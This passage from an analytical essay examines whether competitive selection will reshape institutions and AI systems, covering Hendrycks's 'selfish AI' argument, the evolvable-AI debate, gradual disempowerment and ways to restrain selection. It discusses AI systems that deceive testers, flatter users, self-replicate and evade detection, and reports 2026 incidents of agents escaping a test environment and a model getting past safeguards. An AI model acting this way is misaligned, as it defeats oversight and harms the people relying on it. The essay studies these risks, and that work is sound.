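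If each of Hanson's modes counts as one regime, his figures give a rough idea of how the ratio has changed over the very long run. The regimes became hundreds of times shorter in years, but hunting and farming each lasted about eight or nine doublings, and Hanson writes in a later version of the paper that each mode increased world product by a factor of a few hundred. If an advantage is proportional to growth, its takeover time is also a fixed number of doublings, so the ratio would have stayed roughly the same as growth accelerated. An advantage of a fixed number of percentage points a year would have had far less time to act in each new mode. Two completed modes are too few to establish a rule, and each included many smaller technological changes, from bronze to the printing press, that may have mattered more to institutions.

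### Incentives that keep their direction

Assadi's argument is about traits that are advantageous only at one level of technology. Some incentives favor the same traits even after the technology changes, so new technology doesn't let a society escape them.

Suppose a type starts with 10% of a population and lives through four regimes of 25 years each. Its growth advantage is +2% a year in the first, second and fourth regimes, and −1% in the third. Over the century this adds up to 125 percentage points of relative growth, which multiplies its odds by e^1.25, or about 3.5. Its share rises to about 28%, despite the disadvantage in the third regime. If the advantage instead alternates between +2% and −2%, the gains and losses cancel, and the type is back at 10% after a century.

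In both cases, the final share depends on the average advantage over the whole period, not on how long each regime lasts. If each regime lasted only two and a half years and the same pattern of four repeated ten times, the first type would still have about 28% after a century and the second would still have 10%. Rapid technological change protects a society from an incentive only if it changes what the incentive favours. If faster technology also multiplied every advantage by ten, the first type would reach 28% in ten years instead of a hundred. The second would fluctuate faster but still end each pair of regimes where it began.

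Real incentives rarely alternate so neatly. Suppose a coin toss at the start of each regime decides whether the advantage is +2% or −2% a year. Over four regimes of 25 years, a lucky run one standard deviation above the average would take the type from 10% to about 23%. If the regimes shrink to two and a half years but the advantage stays at 2%, the tosses largely cancel, and the same luck takes it only to about 13%. Assadi has this situation in mind. But if the advantages also grow to 20%, the same luck takes it to about 72%, and equally bad luck leaves it with about 0.5%. Selection then changes society more in a century than it did before, even though it has no lasting direction. So competition may make institutions less stable even if technology changes too fast for any of them to become well adapted.

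New technology has reversed some competitive advantages and left others in place. When iron weapons replaced bronze, states with a small elite of charioteers lost their advantage. But an efficient tax office helped a ruler pay for pikemen in 1500, cannon in 1700 and railways in 1870. Among firms, skill with a wood-fired kiln loses its value when gas arrives, while a habit of reinvesting profits helps with either fuel. Lower unit costs have helped firms in the ages of steam, electricity and computers, though the methods for achieving them changed each time.

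A practice can also gain from change itself. If kilns improve every few years, a workshop that retrains its potters quickly gains a little on its rivals at each change. Suppose it gains 5% each time. With a new kiln every 25 years, its advantage averages about 0.2% a year, and it would take about 2,400 years to grow from 1% of the trade to half. With a new kiln every two years, it would take about 190 years. Faster technological progress speeds up selection for quick retraining because it shortens the regimes.

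This assumes that the workshop stays good at retraining. It may not, since records of real plants show that much of a productive plant's lead fades within a few years. A firm may have handled one change well because a particular manager happened to understand it. If that manager leaves before the next change, the firm keeps its larger share but loses the ability that produced it, and its further growth no longer selects for quick retraining.

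## Selection on AI systems and on institutions that need fewer people

Advanced AI could change competition even if the economy grew no faster. Competition can select among AI systems as well as among firms, and AI systems are far easier to copy than firms. If firms and states stop needing people's work, competition may also stop rewarding them for treating people well.

### Software as a unit of selection

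A successful pottery is hard to duplicate because nobody has written down all the habits that make it profitable. A company with a successful AI system can start a thousand identical copies as soon as it has the computers to run them. Engineers can also change a copy in an afternoon by rewriting its instructions, and replace it a week later.

This quick turnover could make selection much faster. In the earlier example of firms that last twenty years, the favoured type took 919 years, or about 46 generations, to reach half of the population. If AI systems had the same advantage per generation but a generation lasted a week, 46 generations would take less than eleven months.

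But exact copying also removes variation. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out that natural selection needs accurate but imperfect copying. Most computer viruses multiply without changing, so they don't evolve. Variation among AI systems therefore has to come mainly from people, or other AI systems, changing them on purpose. This might speed up evolution. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI systems could pass on what they have learned and improve by design, while organisms have to wait for useful mutations.

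Deliberate change also weakens the comparison with biology. Developers borrow from one another and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection explains less as such borrowing increases. Selection among methods can still be very fast, even if selection among companies' separate lines of systems is weak.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that selection would favour selfish AI systems. He called a system selfish if its behaviour helped it to spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intended anything. His argument has four steps:

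1. AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions. They will differ, because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. New versions will resemble old ones, because developers reuse designs and data even when they train a system from scratch. And people will copy some systems more than others.
2. Competition will weaken human control over which systems spread. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than one that doesn't, so people will hand over more decisions, eventually including the design of new AI.
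3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour.
4. What restrains selfishness among animals won't restrain AI systems much. Animals help their relatives, and they help others that can return the favour. A system far more capable than people would have little reason to do either for them.

Hendrycks concludes that building some AI systems that care about people won't be enough, because other developers will build less scrupulous systems that outcompete them.

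Suppose two firms use AI to buy their supplies. One tells its system never to break the law, and the other tells its system not to get caught. The systems do equally well in 49 deals out of 50, but in the fiftieth, the second system finds an illegal saving that nobody will detect. A third firm that compares only their costs will copy the second system.

Hendrycks's reasoning about self-preservation doesn't require AI systems to want to survive either. Suppose a company uses one AI system to write its newsletter and another to run its payroll. It can switch off the first in a minute, but switching off the second would leave everyone unpaid for a week. When the company has to save money, it is more likely to keep the payroll system. Over time, the systems still running will tend to be those that are hard to remove.

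The first step of the argument is easy to accept but doesn't establish much, because spaniels also meet Lewontin's conditions. Most of the dispute is about the second and third steps.

### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that selection makes animals selfish only when nobody chooses which of them breed. Dog breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. This selection was as competitive as selection in the wild, but it favored different traits. Biologists usually judge whether an animal is domesticated by whether people control its reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

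AI systems have so far been domesticated in this sense, because people decided which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by spreading altered copies of itself across the internet. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated system can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI the opposite of selfish. AI's likely fault is sycophancy, or telling users what pleases them. This could make people with unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions more extreme by confirming what they already believe and feel.

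Hendrycks also expected sycophancy, because a system can spread by seeming useful as well as by being useful. When users can't check the answers, a system can seem useful without being useful. Domestication can therefore produce traits that the breeders would reject if they noticed them.

Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder follows a plan, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and gradually change the breed without meaning to. A developer selects methodically when it tests two versions of an AI system for dishonesty and discards the worse one, while customers mostly select unconsciously.

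Suppose a candid assistant loses 3% of its users each month and a flattering one loses 2%, and both recruit new users at the same rate. The flattering assistant has a growth advantage of about 12% a year, so it would take about 18 years to go from a tenth of users to half. But a developer could test a candid and a flattering version of the same assistant, find that fewer people cancel the flattering one, and release it to everyone in the next update. All of the developer's users would then have the flattering version within weeks, though hardly any of them would have switched developers. The developer might not know that flattery explained the result.

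Selection by developers and customers is closer to domestication than to natural selection, but they often select for traits without meaning to. Developers who judge models by cancellations will get fewer cancellations, just as the simulated market that charged for tokens got short answers, most of them wrong.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The three, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, are more worried than Boudry about both kinds of scenario.

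One concern about developing AI systems the way farmers breed animals is that developers select for intelligence. Farmers could breed animals for thousands of years without making them harder to control, because the traits they wanted didn't help the animals escape. Greater intelligence might help an AI system escape or deceive the people who test it.

They also warn that any imperfect control over reproduction selects for traits that defeat it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million programs are copying themselves across the internet, and one in ten thousand has a variation that makes it harder to find. Each day, security software deletes 99% of the ordinary programs and half of the unusual ones, and the survivors copy themselves until there are a million again. The odds in favour of the unusual type rise fifty-fold a day, so it makes up about 0.5% of the programs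 after one day, 20% after two and 93% after three. If the software had deleted every copy, none would have been left to evolve. This is the reason for the recommendation, reported by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, that human control of AI reproduction be centralised and complete.

Boudry thinks today's AI systems aren't close to becoming such programs, though he doesn't deny that the programs would be dangerous. In *What Does AI Want?*, he explains that a moth's deceptive wing pattern spreads because fooling predators benefits the moth's genes. He thinks a language model gains nothing comparable from deception, because its future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone. In his view, a model that appears to deceive is reproducing the behaviour of deceptive people.

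This seems too strong. An answer that fools a customer may win a renewal, and a system that hides a fault during testing may reach the market while a more transparent one goes back for retraining. Deception can therefore affect which systems spread even if no system wants anything. The size of this effect is unclear, since developers also look for deception and try to remove it. Boudry and Friederich are right that a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without developers selecting against it. They also point out that a system that fakes obedience to avoid being changed must already be somewhat selfish, so passing the test can't be the source of that selfishness.

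Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that developers can judge very complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to rule out. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who watches it do 10,000 has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour and appearance, without understanding genetics. But a hidden fault in a dog endangers only the people near it, whereas a hidden fault in an AI system is present in every copy.

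Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, or did so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but argue that a system able to copy itself makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

One reader of Boudry's post raised the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader saw it as a kind of self-preservation and replication. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. The incident is evidence that agents can do a great deal that nobody asked for, so Boudry's point that AI systems sit idle until someone gives them a task is less reassuring.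 It isn't evidence of natural selection, because it didn't involve some variants leaving more descendants than others.

The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) also notes that both sides think debates about AI risk focus too much on human-level intelligence. Rabies, for example, manipulates its host without being intelligent. They disagree mainly about how near the danger is and whether to act before that is known. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty doesn't justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. Boudry answers that precaution does harm too, and blames it for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution that nuclear power would have avoided.

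In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) think the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation until somebody can measure it. They propose that risk assessors check whether an AI deployment has become able to evolve, as well as how capable or deceptive the model is.

AI systems that help choose their successors would be a difficult case for such a measure. Boudry and Friederich expect this selection to be no blinder than selection by people, because the systems would plan it. But planning protects people only if the planner's goals match theirs. Suppose an AI system grades a hundred candidate successors and gives slightly higher marks to those that answer as it does. The developer releases the candidate with the highest mark, and that candidate grades the next hundred. People approve every release, so they still formally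 control reproduction, yet a trait that none of them chose becomes more common each time.

### When institutions need fewer people

AI could also change which firms and states succeed. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine fear that a state that can get its wealth and security from AI will need its people as little as a state that lives on oil does. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to culture and the whole economy. People have been able to influence all three because none could run without them, and they could gradually lose that influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

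A cultural custom that left most people too ill or distracted to work used to weaken any society that adopted it. If machines do the work, a society could adopt the same custom and produce as much as before, so competition would no longer remove it.

Suppose a small country has ten accounting firms. Each takes in £5 million a year, employs 100 people at £40,000, and makes a profit of £500,000 after its other costs. One firm replaces 80 of its staff with AI that costs £10,000 a year per job, which saves it £2.4 million a year. It uses half of this to cut its prices, and its profit still rises to £1.7 million. A rival that matches its prices but keeps its staff loses £700,000 a year. The rival's owner may hold out for a while if he likes his employees and has some savings, but eventually he has to automate, sell up or close.

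Once all ten firms have automated, 800 of the 1,000 accountants have lost their jobs, and total wages have fallen from £40 million to £8 million. If the state takes 30% of wages in tax, this revenue falls from £12 million to £2.4 million. The lost £9.6 million is 40% of the £24 million the firms save together, so the state could recover it from their profits and their customers. If it also paid the 800 former accountants £10,000 each, it would need to take about 73% of the savings.

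So there is enough money, but the state now depends on different people. It used to need a thousand employees, who could strike or emigrate. Now it needs ten owners and whoever supplies the AI, who can threaten to move to a country that pays its former accountants nothing. The 800 can still vote, and if that makes the government look after them, the chain stops there. Drago and Laine worry that a government with little need of its voters would be under less pressure to listen to them.

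The example assumes that the accountants don't find other work. People who lost their jobs to machines have usually found other jobs, but advanced AI by definition could do almost all of those too. The early data on firms that use AI don't show the chain starting, but that AI still needs people to work beside it, so the data are weak evidence about AI that doesn't.

### Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, that most people could lose power in this way, but he doubts that everyone would. He thinks the convincing versions of the story either need AI that doesn't represent people's interests (misaligned AI) or end with a few people holding most of the power.

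He starts with capital, such as shares, land and machines, which people may still own after they lose their wages and which AI can invest on their behalf. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, the ease of making more of them should push those wages down to roughly what it costs to run them, leaving them little to save. If they earn more than that, governments could tax it at over 50% and give the money to people. In the accounting example, the £24 million still goes to people, but not to those who lost their jobs.

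He makes a similar point about culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would decide what sells. Those who fell for harmful products would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were flourishing. This selection by imitation would favour good products as long as the harm from bad ones showed up soon enough for others to notice.

Davidson then asks how the people in charge could lose power. The leading states and AI companies have perhaps dozens of people at the top. If AI is aligned with them, it will be a truthful and extremely capable adviser that warns them where their rivalry is heading. Because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly, he expects them to be able to reach an agreement. Even if they couldn't, he suggests, they might wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then come out to control whatever those systems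 had won.

He also asks how strong the pressure to "compete viciously" is. He finds no concrete case in *Gradual Disempowerment* where competition would strongly reward something that kills or ruins people, such as no longer growing food, and no estimate of whether that reward would outweigh people's wealth, their legal powers and the help of aligned AI.

Such an estimate would depend on the share of output that support takes and the return on investing it instead, as a rough calculation shows. If one state spends 10% of its output on supporting people who don't work, and its rival invests the same share at a return of 20% a year, the rival grows about 2 percentage points faster and doubles in size relative to the first state every 35 years. If output then grows a hundredfold and the cost of support stays the same, support takes only 0.1% of output, the rival's advantage falls to 0.02 percentage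 points, and the doubling takes about 3,500 years. Davidson thinks supporting everyone alive today would be very cheap in such an economy. If so, competition through growth would put little pressure on a state to abandon them.

The pressure would be greater if people expected their incomes to rise with output, because supporting them would still take 10% of output. It would also be greater if a small lead could decide a war. The calculation therefore supports Davidson more on whether people survive than on whether they keep an equal share of what the economy produces.

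Davidson gives two further reasons for thinking the problem less urgent than a sudden seizure of power. First, people would see it develop over years and could respond with the help of AI. Second, AI that is only slightly misaligned might not stay that way, because people would set millions of copies to work on alignment. If those copies were good enough to make progress, AI would become steadily more trustworthy. If they sabotaged the work, people would face the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power. Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

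### The replies

Kulveit answered that alignment wouldn't settle the matter, at least if alignment means that AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves. A government's AI systems might serve the government as an institution, and officials could then end up signing whatever the systems prepared. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would be turning into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that.

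He also doubted that legal ownership guarantees control. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the monarch, who once had a large say in setting and spending them and now has almost none. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this.

Kulveit argued that savers may find it hard to own a share of everything when the economy is changing radically, and that property rights depend on the state to enforce them. Davidson replied that this is already true of property rights. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf explained the difference: a worker who loses his savings can keep earning, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. They added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A commenter noted that the same rules would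 keep out most AI systems too. This seems right, which suggests that wealth would go to the few people with access to the best investments, as Davidson expects.

One of Kulveit's co-authors was less sure that leaders would want to prevent the outcome. A leader might knowingly accept an arrangement that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leaves everything to his AI. Once some leaders accept, those who refuse fall behind and may lose their chance to affect the long run. The co-author also expected safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI. If so, people could know how to align AI and still not use the safe version, because their rivals wouldn't use it either.

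### Davidson's strongest version of the case

Davidson then tried to make the most convincing version of the argument he could. His scenario has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of states and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular markets. The AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't well aligned. Anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that do a little for their owner and spend more than 99% of what they control on aims of their own.

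People who see the problem use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Others see it at first but join in, then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as that AI deserves to inherit the world or that nothing twenty years away matters. In the Price equation, the first change is selection and the second is transmission. Companies find that customers dislike hearing about the danger, so they sell AI that plays it down. Governments can't make a deal, because each side would have to open its AI to inspection by an AI it has no reason to trust.

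A version of this could happen even if developers knew how to align AI. Customers might prefer flattery to the truth, companies might stop offering truthful systems, and the companies' own staff might come to believe the flattering ones. Christiano suggested that a few people could still keep their share of the world's wealth by copying the winning strategy. But Davidson thinks they might hold less than 1% of that wealth and lose any vote about how to use the rest.

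Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected and calls it a coherent threat, though he doesn't consider it a large one. AI has to be truthful where people can check its claims, and he thinks this truthfulness might carry over to claims they can't check. Employees of AI companies would also have strong reasons to want honest advice for themselves.

Even if Davidson is right that the danger depends mostly on misalignment, people's economic importance affects how much harm misalignment does. As someone points out in the comments, terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, partly because they needed them. A ruler who despised his farmers still had to keep enough of them alive to bring in the harvest. If machines brought it in, the farmers' fate would depend entirely on what the ruler, or his AI, wanted for them.

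## What can weaken or stop selection

Premise 5 of the argument about speed is that nothing stops selection before it reshapes society. Assadi describes three conditions, any one of which might be enough to stop it: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. If none holds, he finds it difficult to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future.

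### World government

Assadi defines a world government as a body with a monopoly on legitimate force wherever people live, including in space. Among independent states, a country that grew 2 percentage points a year faster by letting its factories poison the sea would gradually overtake countries that forbade this. A world government could close the factories or fine the country more than it gained. Poisoning the sea would then make a country poorer, so competition would no longer spread the practice.

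The largest political units have grown from small bands to superpowers, but no government has ever ruled the whole world. Countries might give up power voluntarily, but today's international bodies mostly can't use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries use civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from any it finds trying to build nuclear weapons.

One country might instead conquer the rest, and advanced AI could make this easier if that country's economy grew much faster than the others. Assadi points out that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That looks high. Britain's output relative to the rest of the world's rose about 17-fold, and the same rise would take a country from 15% to about 76%, though that might still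 be enough to conquer the rest.

AI could also speed up economic growth in several countries at once, which would leave the balance of power roughly unchanged. And a country with a small economy can still deter one with a large economy. North Korea's output is about a twentieth of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than the size of its economy would suggest.

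A world government would also have to last. Even a million years would be only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. AI officials that never aged could help it last longer, which would be terrible if the government were bad. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warns that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no rivals. Competition can destroy things people value, but it also punishes some kinds of misgovernment, and a world government would not face that pressure.

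### Agreements without a government

Competitors can sometimes restrain themselves. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of fishing licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved one place along every day. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. A faster boat no longer brought a fisher more fish, because he couldn't use it to take the best water every morning.

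Agreements between states are harder to make. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states fight wars when both would save lives and money by settling beforehand. One reason is that they may disagree about who would win, and neither can prove its strength without revealing secrets that would weaken it. Another is that they can't bind themselves to keep an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of the land. But the land would make that country stronger, and nothing would stop it from trying to take the rest later.

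Advanced AI might help with both problems. New cryptographic methods could let a state prove one fact about its weapons without revealing anything else. Two rivals could also build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement even if one side later regrets it. A simpler option that doesn't require AI is for each side to deposit a large sum with a third party and lose it if it cheats.

Treaty bots require each side to trust a machine that its enemy helped to build. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest had to write software for a nuclear inspection device. The software had to look honest to expert reviewers but accept fake warheads. The winning program changed the number of bytes it analysed during an inspection, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a weapon. A country could use such a program to get credit for dismantling weapons that it had kept.

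Some writers expect AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident of this. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, reading their code may reveal little about what they will do. AI could also make lies more convincing. Any agreement would be easier with fewer parties, which is why Davidson expects a few dozen leaders with good AI advisers to reach one.

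### Defence

A society that nobody can conquer can grow slowly without losing its land. Farmers displaced foragers across the continents, but for thousands of years no farmers could reach the most remote islands. The people of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, continued to forage partly for this reason, and some still do.

A group that expected to become this safe could compete as hard as everyone else until then, and afterwards spend its resources on what it valued. This is Christiano's strategy-stealing, except that it ends once the group is safe. The group would have to be willing to wait, perhaps for a very long time. Assadi mentions one possible route to this safety: the expansion of the universe, which will separate groups of galaxies from one another in tens of billions of years.

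In the shorter term, AI could help either attackers or defenders. A program that finds weaknesses in computer systems can help an owner repair them or a thief break in. A defensive advantage protects a society only until someone invents a way around it, as happened to the islanders when other people built better ships.

Defence also doesn't limit competition within a society. If an island is safe from invasion but its firms compete without rules, the least scrupulous ones can still take over its economy.

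### The chance that none of the three holds

Assadi combines the conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He doesn't give numbers. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of a world government, a 40% chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 30% chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The probability that none of the three occurs is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%.

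The formula gives a lower bound because a world government could exist and still let competition continue. If she also thinks there is a 20% chance that humanity first goes extinct or loses control to AI, the figure falls to about 17%. To get it below 1%, she would have to give each condition a chance of more than 78%, or be almost certain of one of them. Assadi's main point is that a person needs quite confident beliefs about the future to dismiss the possibility.

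But the bound assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. If she thinks competition would still have a 50% chance of producing a future people would have accepted, her 21% falls to about 10%. Slack, law and fixed goals might each be a reason to think so.

### Slack and law

Slack can protect a whole way of life. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller mentions the Amish, who reject much modern technology and still farm in the richest large economy in the world. Keller thinks a feudal neighbour would have conquered a society like theirs. The Amish are safe partly because American law protects their land, so this slack depends on government as well as wealth.

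Wealth may also make people less willing to fight. Assadi cites Ben Garfinkel's argument that prosperity has two opposing effects. It creates more wealth to seize, but it also makes people care less about each extra dollar. Garfinkel's evidence suggests that people become satisfied quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal. This depends on present human psychology, though, and an AI system or a future ruler might always want more.

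Law, by contrast, can change what competition rewards without making it less fierce. In the potters' town, a charge of £3 a pot stopped the polluter's business from growing. Goldstein and Salib defend this approach in general terms in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026). They argue that markets, with democratic governments to correct their failures, are the best institutions for the far future, even with advanced AI and settlements in space. They think longtermists, people especially concerned with the distant future, have paid too little attention to how well these institutions adapt.

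Their best argument is a comparison with Karl Marx, who saw that industry put pressure on wages and concentrated capital in few hands, and predicted a crisis. The pressures were real, but wages rose and political power spread, because democracies built welfare states and markets created jobs that nobody had foreseen. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil also looked unstoppable until the American government broke it up. On this view, a forecast that extends one harmful trend and ignores the response to it will usually be too pessimistic.

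They also doubt that AI could replace markets with a central plan. A planner with enough computers could process any amount of information, but people can't put into words much of what the planner would need to know. A customer may be unable to say how much she would pay for a blue pot until she sees one on a stall at £12.

The intelligence curse is a reason to doubt the comparison with Marx, because the governments and employers who made those concessions needed workers and soldiers. Goldstein and Salib say that liberal institutions may need radical changes, partly because AI voters that can easily copy themselves could break elections.

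A state's laws also apply only where it can enforce them, and heavily taxed firms can move abroad. A democracy can choose much of what competition rewards among its own firms, but to keep that choice it needs neighbours who agree, or a way to stay safe if they don't.

### Goals that never change

Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi explains why AI might end this, drawing on *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Software doesn't age, and error correction can preserve a complicated set of goals exactly. If a system's goals drifted, its maintainers could restore an earlier version. A civilisation that relied on such systems to make its decisions and enforce its laws could keep the same values for as long as it survived.

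Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future, provided that some group of people, however small, had decided the goals. Even a dictator who made his own wishes permanent would satisfy the definition, so avoiding an evolutionary future doesn't guarantee a good one.

Fixed goals don't stop selection by themselves, either. Suppose ten states each hand their government to an AI system whose goals can never change. The state whose system gives the most weight to expansion may still grow until it controls nearly everything. In the Price equation, fixing the goals removes the change within states but leaves the selection between them. It may even make that selection more effective, because the states that grow fastest never lose the goals that make them grow.

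Lock-in stops selection if one system controls everything or if several systems permanently enforce an agreement. It therefore makes Assadi's conditions last longer once they exist. If none of them exists, lock-in could make the winner of an unrestrained competition permanent.

### The dispute over inevitability

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argues that people have no real choice in the matter. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but it eventually reaches the bottom.

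If one inventor refuses to build something, it seems that another soon will, because people can arrive at the same invention independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other's work. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a society with street grids, currency and tax officials, although it had developed apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years.

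That shows that new methods tend to appear, but not that people always use them. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport.

Barnett and colleagues' better argument is that technologies are harder to restrict when giving them up means losing a competitive advantage. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. People appear to have given up human cloning, but they have had little temptation to pursue it so far because any advantage would take decades or centuries to arrive. AI that could do every job would offer a large advantage quickly and have no substitute.

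If a country gives up a technology that would have added half a percentage point to its annual growth, after thirty years it is about 14% poorer than it would have been. If the technology would have added 20 points a year, the country ends up with about one four-hundredth of the output it could have had. Voters might accept the first loss for a principle, but the second would leave them at the mercy of any neighbour that had kept the technology.

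Drago's best reply is the history of renewable energy. Wind and solar power once cost too much to compete with fossil fuels, but governments and investors supported them until they could. Selection could then favour them, and no country had to give up electricity. Drago wants similar support for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. He thinks this is possible because few researchers can advance the field, so their choices matter, and because people will pay for tools that keep them employed. He adds that the support has to come early, while people still have wages to spend.

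Whether AI can follow the example of renewable energy depends on how closely tools that need workers can substitute for full automation. Electricity from wind boils a kettle as well as electricity from coal. But as Barnett and colleagues point out, a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. If human labour adds only cost, subsidies for tools that need workers would have to continue indefinitely.

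Drago also says that their theory can't be tested, because whenever people successfully restrict a technology, the theory's defenders can say that the technology wasn't decisive. This is a fair complaint about the theory as it stands, but someone could answer it by estimating in advance how much advantage several technologies would give, then checking which ones governments managed to restrict.

Kulveit objects that the examples come from a world whose societies had little ability to act together, and he expects that ability to grow. A civilisation that could form intentions as a whole could choose among technologies. He sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who make human labour worthless. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the second group has more money, but that is a prediction about who will win, so they would be conceding that the outcome isn't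 fixed yet.

Keller accepts much of the determinism but still thinks choices matter. He argues that Britain was going to lose its empire anyway, but that Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Delaying a technology can also matter. Barnett and colleagues treat a generation without human cloning as a short pause, but a commenter on Kulveit's post observes that a pause that long before superhuman AI might be very useful, since people could use it to learn how to build the AI safely.

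Part of the dispute is about values. In the same discussion, Barnett said he would object if AI systems seized power by force. But he thinks the result would probably be good, or at least neutral, if people gradually handed power over through law and trade. He also expects faster progress to save billions of lives through medicine. Someone who believes this has little reason to look for ways to stop selection.

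### The AI companies in 2026

A small test of restraint among the leading AI companies came in February 2026, when, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to develop the most advanced AI more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called such agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. That month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got past its safeguards and reached the internet. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said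 that the pause hurt its competitive position. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. As an experiment, it also began waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it to help design more capable ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that continuing smaller experiments will make up for part of the delay, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

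None of this is selection, because no leading company had disappeared or shrunk for being careful. Anthropic's change in February fits a fear of falling behind, which is a kind of foresight. If companies race because they expect a careful company to lose, a believable promise from their rivals could change their behaviour at once. But promises won't protect careful companies if they really do lose, and someone would then have to change what customers and investors reward.

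There is a little evidence of market pressure. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported in September that the companies' pledges had unsettled some of the startups that depend on their models, though this doesn't mean those startups have left. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, according to the Chinese edition of the UA.News article. But a broker recommended the shares and Anthropic joined an important stock index on the same day, so the rise doesn't show that investors like delays.

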